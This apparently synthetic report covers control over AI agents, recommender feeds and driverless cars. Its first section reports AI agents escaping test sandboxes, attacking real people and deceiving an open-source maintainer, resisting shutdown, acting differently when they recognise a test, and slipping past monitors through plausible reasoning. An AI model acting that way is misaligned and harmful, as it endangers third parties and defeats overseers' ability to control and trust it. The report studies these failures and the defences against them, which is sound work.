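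Anthropic's Siren honeypot system has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. A task may stress urgency, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or authorises it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds each flawed one, so the model cannot affect real systems.

Anthropic records separately whether a model reaches outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use lacks reasonable authorisation. Unauthorised use occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

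The newest models' rate is less than a tenth of Mythos 5's, but they still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 would be fairly satisfactory for an operator who only wants an agent to leave other people's passwords alone, but not for one who needs it to stay in the sandbox. Anthropic is not sure what caused the improvement, although training on examples about boundaries may have helped. It also warns against treating the figures as rates for ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to be tempting and the models ran without the finished products' safeguards.

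Clear rules had a large effect here too. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The rate fell to about 2% or less for the newest models. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

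### The July 2026 incident in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. To measure the most they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the 122 runs.

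Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

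The institute had allowed internet access, so this was not an escape from a sandbox. The agents broke a limit implied only by the purpose of the exercise, and nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way. In some runs, errors in the task led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the rules. But agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the errors cannot fully explain the behaviour.

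In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. A long-running agent periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers restarted the task from edited summaries, with a simulator in place of the real internet, and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

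With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

That last result comes closest to testing whether a stop order persists. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A model might also be more likely to follow an order in a direct message than in a summary. But a summary may be the agent's only remaining record of an order it received hours earlier, so an order that works only in a direct message does not persist.

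Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Asking a model about its limits is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this.

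They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, for the runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
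| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. The table also shows no general trend towards obedience. Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% and then to 32%. Greater capability may not increase the danger from a model that wouldn't attack even if it could, but it removes the obstacles for a model that would.

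### When a model recognises the test

Models often reason about whether they are being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it thinks nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A model that recognises that its behaviour is being tested may instead behave better than usual.

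The size of this second effect depends on how often the model recognises the test. Let *a* be the share of runs in which it does, *s* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. The observed rate is then

*r* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs overall but never when it recognises the test. The rate that matters most to someone deploying the model is *u*, how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise the test. If it recognises the test in 80% of runs, *u* is 0.01/0.2, or 5%. If it recognises the test in 98% of runs, *u* is 50%. If it always recognises the test, the result contains no information about *u*.

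In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, so its bad result is fairly easy to interpret. Anthropic's later models did better but mentioned this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. The same doubt applies to the fall in unauthorised use in the sandbox tests.

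This awareness is not always visible in what a model writes. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic also examines its models' internal workings during behavioural audits. Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how the awareness changed behaviour. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has measured something like *a* but has not separated *s* from *u*.

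AI models may be most likely to suspect they are being tested when the tests are about control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, most often in scenarios about shutdown and high autonomy. The institute argues that monitoring in actual use should replace pre-release testing as the main basis of control.

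A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its models took part in cybersecurity exercises after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. For this reason among others, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour causes catastrophic harm from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

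### Limits outside the model

Most of these tests measure trained obedience, meaning how often a model obeys when it could do otherwise. Operators can also set limits that do not depend on the model's choice. They can withhold a password, require a person to approve each payment, or end the process from another computer. In Palisade's experiments, the model could tamper with the shutdown script but had no control over the computer's power supply, so a resistance rate of 97% does not mean that the experimenters were unable to stop it.

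In the British incident, UK AISI was able to stop the agents from outside, but for about three days nobody knew that they needed stopping. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the first security alert came on 28 July. It came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no system designed to watch the test as it ran. Within an hour of the alert, UK AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines, and the agents' persistence made no difference.

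Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but developers respond by giving agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If failures become a tenth as likely but the possible damage grows twentyfold, the expected damage doubles. Restricting an agent's permissions directly limits the damage a failure can do, regardless of how often the model fails.

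Permissions also limit what the agent can do for its operator, and they don't control what it uses its access for. An agent that needs to read a company's files to answer questions can read the same files for a forbidden purpose. This may be why gathering information had the highest failure rate in ControlBench. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can sometimes distinguish the purposes, but it may accept a bad justification. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

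Outside limits can also fail through human error, as happened with the mistaken internet connection. Training models to obey then provides a useful second line of defence, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

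Ending an agent's process, or even withdrawing the whole model, does not undo what the agent has already done. During the British test, one agent left accounts and instructions on the software platform GitHub, which later agents found and used. UK AISI could stop its own machines without help, but it needed GitHub's cooperation to remove what the agents had left there.

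## Field experiments and audits of recommender systems

The company that runs a recommender system can rewrite its ranking rule or switch it off at any time, and the system has no means of resisting because it only puts items in order. The company has much less control over how a new order affects users, the people who write the posts, and public debate. Users and governments have less control than the company because they usually have to act through it.

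Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. Some run fake accounts and record what a platform shows those accounts. Others recruit real users and change which feed they see, often with a browser extension and without the platform's help.

### How a feed gets its order

A large platform may hold billions of items, far too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app. A fast, rough method therefore retrieves a small pool of candidates, and a slower one scores each of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the usual formula:

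score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*u*, *i*) + …

Here *u* is the user and *i* is the item. Each *f* is typically the predicted chance of some response, such as a like or a reply, and each *w* is the weight of that response. The system learns the predictions from past behaviour, while the company usually sets the weights by testing different values on random groups of users and comparing the results. The feed shows the items with the highest scores first.

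Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and the company raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 5:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score when a reply counts 1 | Score when a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A local news report | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| A political insult | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The order reverses, although every prediction stays the same. The formula does not account for how users respond to the new order. If users reply to the insult, the system will predict more replies to similar posts, and people who want attention may start writing more insults.

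Changing the ranking weights cannot add a post to a feed if the system never retrieved it as a candidate. Anyone who can only re-rank the feed therefore has less control than the company, which can also change what the system retrieves.

### The "not interested" button

Many platforms let users mark an item as unwanted. In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data from more than 20,000 volunteers to test four such controls on YouTube. Even the most effective one, a button for blocking a channel, prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations.

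*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used fake accounts and got better results than Mozilla. Each account watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of the topic. The "Not interested" button removed an average of 88% of recommendations on that topic from the homepage. The results may differ partly because a fake account rejects the same topic repeatedly, while a person rejects an occasional video and expects the platform to infer what was wrong with it.

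Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's mobile app. They first gave an account an interest by having it watch videos on one topic. They then copied its viewing history to new accounts by replaying its network traffic, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently. In a preliminary test with cooking, videos on the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for an account that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last share was indistinguishable from that of an account with no history.

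The main experiment had five runs for each of three topics. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again while their twins kept rejecting it. A relapse means that the account that resumed watching then saw significantly more of the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest (without interest) | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
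|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% (8.5%) | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% (1.5%) | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% (1.5%) | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse counts as a loss of control depends on the user. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking will want the videos back, but someone trying to give up gambling will not. Both may send TikTok the same signals, and the platform treats watching as a sign of interest.

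Kaplan and colleagues warn that real people are less persistent than the test accounts and have more than one interest. A statistically significant drop in unwanted videos can still disappoint the person who pressed the button. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports a more critical assessment by the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for the largest platforms. The Commission found that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The academic test may have been too short to detect this. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this also prevents outsiders from finding out why the results differ.

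### Requests in plain language

A button can reject one video, but it cannot express a wish such as "less about politics after 8 p.m." Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec to let users type such requests. It adds a term to the usual score:

score(*u*, *i*) + *w*<sub>c</sub>*v*(*u*, *i*, *r*)

The new function *v* estimates how well item *i* satisfies request *r* from user *u*, and *w*<sub>c</sub> sets the weight of the request relative to past behaviour. A large language model could estimate *v* directly, but it would have to score every item again for each request, which is impossible with billions of items.

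The researchers therefore had a language model judge 220,000 examples in advance, made from simulated requests and films from a public dataset. They then trained two smaller components to imitate its judgements. One turns a request into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a film, and multiplying the two lists gives an estimate of *v*. The system can calculate the films' numbers beforehand, so a new request needs only one run of a language model. This is fast enough to influence which items the system retrieves as well as how it ranks them.

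In a simulation, the researchers tried to turn one person's film recommendations into another's. Ordinary filters for genre and decade closed most of the gap, and CTRL-Rec cut what remained by roughly 30% to 45%. The researchers also tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, who spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with CTRL-Rec added. On a seven-point scale, the users' ratings rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for how much control they had and from 3.2 to 6.2 for how easily they could express what they wanted. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%.

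The users marked 16% of films as interesting with CTRL-Rec and 14% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the extra control did not reduce engagement, but a test of 19 people could easily miss a loss large enough to matter to a company. Film enthusiasts who volunteer for a study are also unusually willing to describe what they want. Most of the films were well known, so they were probably in the language model's training data, unlike a newly posted video. The system cannot handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as half comedies and half documentaries.

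Even simple requests have uneven results. "Movies with a green ogre" produced two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

### How many people use the controls

Carroll and colleagues describe existing controls as rarely used. One reason is that many people do not know about them. In a survey of 300 American adults for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed, though most of those who knew about it had used it. To find the equivalent on TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu, where few would think to look, or hold a finger on the video.

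Defaults matter too. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked active American users of X, formerly Twitter, which of its two feeds they used in 2023. Users could change feeds by switching tabs, but 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Some of them no doubt preferred it. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, were more likely to have been to college, and used X more for news. A control that works well for them may do little for other users.

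### What happened when Facebook changed its weights

Facebook has made changes much like the one in the example with three posts. According to internal documents that The Washington Post described in 2021, Facebook started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in its ranking in 2017. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and remained as active as before.

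Facebook made a larger change in 2018, which had unintended results. It gave more weight to comments and reshares to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and relatives. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe had told Facebook that they were posting more negative material because it now reached more people. Although Facebook had complete control of the weights, it could not control how the parties responded to them.

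Platforms can also apply a change to only some users. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok withheld these changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. This is a sound way to measure whether a safeguard works, and it shows how precisely a platform can control its own system. Users in the control group had no say in whether they received the changes.

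### Re-ranking hostile posts

Outside researchers can now run similar experiments without a platform's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model classed political posts as hostile if they showed at least four of eight signs, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

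Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate is rather uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly.

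*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and compared five new rankings with the platforms' own. The first promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and the second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. The third added news from 95 credible outlets. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value, and the fifth replaced some with posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

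Together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-term growth in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year.

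The experiment had ten main outcomes. If these were independent and the rankings had no effect, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test. The reduction in hostility would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but it is similar in size to the effects in earlier experiments, including the one on X. The rankings had no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy for the other side.

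Some results differed from what the rankings' designers intended. The ranking that added news was meant to make people better informed but did not measurably do so, although it reduced hostility more than the average ranking did. It also worsened people's reported experience of social media, as did the ranking that challenged stereotypes, possibly because both replaced posts that users valued or showed them more unpleasant news.

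The same set of changes reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes.

These experiments probably miss part of what would happen if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Politicians and journalists also had no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants. Stray and colleagues expect the full effect to be larger for both reasons. That is plausible, but Facebook's experience in 2018 shows that writers can adapt in ways that the company changing the ranking doesn't expect.

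### Switching the algorithm off

One remedy for a harmful ranking algorithm is to switch it off. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This changed the political content those users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Many readers took the result as evidence that the algorithm had little political influence.

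Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed had no significant effect on attitudes.

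The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations, and it boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored the feed they started with.

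The experiment randomized who switched feeds, but not which feed people had used before. As Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in some unmeasured way that made them easier to influence. The results also cover only one platform, under one owner, during one summer. Even so, they undermine the inference from the Meta experiment, because turning off an algorithmic feed may change nothing if the feed has already influenced its users.

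Switching feeds in either direction did not affect hostility between the parties, although demoting hostile posts did so within a week on the same platform. A chronological feed changes many things at once and does not specifically target hostile posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) offers more specific evidence from a controlled experiment, in which a ranking that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised. Changing what the ranking rewards may therefore reduce hostility more than removing the ranking.

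### Incentives and technical limits

Users may have poor control over their feeds more for business reasons than technical ones. Platforms earn money from attention, and X's algorithmic feed held people's attention better than its chronological one. TikTok has advised users that the best way to shape their feed is to use the app, which leaves its recommendations dependent on what people watch. A company could make videos easier to reject by putting a button for it on the screen. CTRL-Rec suggests that much richer controls are practical, at least for films.

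The field experiments complicate this argument, because better rankings did not always reduce engagement. Stray and colleagues infer that at least some platforms could still benefit society without losing business. If so, incentives alone do not explain why companies have not adopted such rankings. But an effect that researchers consider small may still matter to a company. For a platform with a billion users, losing 0.37 minutes per user a day would add up to about six million hours a day.

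Technical obstacles also limit users' control. Konomi points out in *Enabling Intelligent User Control in AI-Driven Recommender Systems* that the most powerful recommenders are hard to interpret, so users cannot easily tell why an item appeared or how to get a better one. Most people also state only a few of their preferences, and the system has to infer the rest from what they do. When someone asks for long history documentaries but watches short comedy clips, no formula can settle whether the request or the viewing represents what they want.

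Incentives and design choices probably explain most of why it is hard to get rid of an unwanted topic, since the button already works fairly well with persistent use. They explain much less of why it is hard to make public debate friendlier. The researchers in these experiments had no advertising to sell and could rank posts as they wished, yet their changes had only small effects, some of them unwelcome.

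### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in plain language the main parameters that determine their recommendations, and to explain any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. That version might show everyone in a country the same popular videos.

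A feed without profiling is of limited use if people cannot keep it switched on. In October 2025, after the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court of first instance ordered the company to let Facebook and Instagram users keep such a feed once they had chosen it. Until then, the apps had switched back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. But experience at X suggests that most people would stay on the default feed even if their choice lasted.

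The Commission has relied more on the largest platforms' broader duty to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its endless scroll, broke the Act. TikTok called the finding "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a similar finding against Meta in July, which included personalised recommendations among the addictive features.

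The case most directly about ranking dates from 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them in a row. They studied about 20,000 videos along with internal company documents, and Martin quotes an official as saying they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Officials described the case as a challenge to a business model and, as far as they knew, the first of its kind in the world.

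TikTok can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of annual global revenue. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts this as the fifth preliminary finding in the proceedings against TikTok. The group notes that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

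The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. The TikTok audit gives this some support, since explicitly rejecting videos usually worked better than skipping them. But a feed that depended on explicit requests would have little information about the many users who never make any.

The KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. If the final text requires no more than that, a platform might comply by adding one explicit signal to its formula and giving it a weight close to zero.

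## Operating records of driver assistance and driverless cars

Two cars with similar sensors and software may be controlled by different people. In one, a driver watches the road and must correct any mistake the software makes. In the other, nobody sits at the wheel, and the company that owns the car decides where it may go and what it does when something goes wrong. Driverless cars have now covered enough miles on public roads to partly test the natural assumption that people have more control when there is a driver.

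### Levels of automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels by how they divide the work of driving between human and machine. The levels do not measure how well a car drives.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
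| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, gives examples of the levels of driving automation in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which anyone can buy, are Level 2. Level 3 cars are very rare. The robotaxis run by Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, are Level 4, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

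Engineers call the specified conditions the operational design domain. It may limit a car to a mapped area, certain types of road or good weather. A Level 4 car also needs a fallback for situations it cannot handle, usually stopping in the safest place it can reach. Level 3 differs mainly in that a human has to take over in those situations.

### What a supervising driver can do

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, uses "controllability" in a narrow sense. It means how likely the driver, or others nearby, are to avert harm once a fault has put them in danger. Engineers assign each hazard to one of four classes:

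- C0: controllable in general
- C1: simply controllable
- C2: normally controllable
- C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable

A radio that suddenly gets louder may startle drivers, but nearly all will keep the car on the road. Few could do so if the steering turned sharply by itself at high speed. Engineers combine a rating of how easily drivers can keep control with ratings for the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises, to determine how rigorously they must develop the part.

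These ratings assume a driver who is fit to drive. A driver who has stopped paying attention may fail to correct a fault that an alert driver could handle easily. A driverless car has no driver to correct faults, so engineers have to design the car to handle them itself.

A supervising driver may not have enough time to take over, which requires noticing the problem, working out what is happening, and then braking or steering. Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead that its software has missed. If the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s every second, it needs 90 metres to stop, which leaves the driver 60 metres, or two seconds, to respond. A driver who takes four seconds hits the lorry at about 88 km/h. With a warning 300 metres from the lorry, the same driver would stop with 90 metres to spare. A Level 3 car is supposed to give such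 a warning, but a Level 2 car cannot warn of an obstacle it has not recognised.

The driver in this example could override the system at any moment but still had too little control to prevent the crash. According to IIHS, supervising is monotonous, which makes it hard for people to stay attentive, and many drivers trust the technology too much. Better software may make this worse by giving drivers less practice at intervening. If a system makes one serious mistake in every 100 hours of driving, someone who drives for an hour a day will need to intervene about once every three months, without notice.

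The most direct test would compare the same software on the same roads with and without a supervisor. IIHS counted 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for a person to report to the police. A human was supervising in 25 of them, but IIHS calculated a crash rate only for driverless operation. Even if the mileage with supervisors were available, the comparison might mislead, because companies tend to use supervisors where they trust the software least.

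### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo publishes a large driverless record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports these numbers of crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
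| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates*, a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers covering an earlier 56.7 million miles, similarly matches vehicle types, road types and locations.

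Weighting the human crash rate by where the fleet drives can change the comparison a great deal. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. For a fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is five. If that fleet has three crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 40% lower than that of people driving in the same places, even though it equals the human average for the city. The adjustment is sensible, but Waymo lacks the data to make a similar one for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

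Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The airbag figures show a similar advantage without any such adjustment, so the adjustment for unreported crashes cannot explain most of the difference.

IIHS independently reached a similar result, although it too relied on Waymo for the mileage. Its researchers read the reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's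 rate was 81% lower.

This comparison probably favours the human drivers because it counts all the crashes that Waymo should have reported but only those that people did report, and about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. But the researchers also had to judge which crashes were likely to be reported. For example, they counted a crash as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

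The results for single cities are less stable. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures may be right, because they cover different kinds of crash and different years, and use different methods of comparison. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than the rate for human drivers, but the sample was small.

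An average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers but cannot calculate their crash rate, since nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo can partly rule out the explanation that its cars do better because they are new. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

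Most of the remaining injury crashes involving Waymo's cars may be beyond the company's direct control. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, the IIHS study found that the cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Waymo can program how its cars brake but cannot control the drivers behind them.

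The evidence is most limited for the most serious crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count also leaves out crashes for which Waymo could not get the police report in time.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these roads, an equally safe fleet would still have about a 7% chance of completing 271 million miles without a fatal crash.

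### What remote staff can do

Waymo's cars can send a request for help to a person. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey wrote to Waymo and six other companies about their remote staff. His office says these staff give approvals or clarifications when a car encounters a confusing situation, while the software remains responsible for the driving.

Waymo told Markey that its remote assistance workers do not steer or drive its cars, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

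Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, or roughly one for every 41 cars, according to Futurism. One assistant could handle 41 cars if each needed a minute of help every hour. But if a power cut put out the traffic lights and all 41 cars requested help at once, the last would wait 80 minutes, assuming each request took two minutes. Remote assistance therefore works best for cars that can wait safely, and it does not help a car that misreads the road without detecting the error, because that car does not request help.

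### Stopping and correcting a whole fleet

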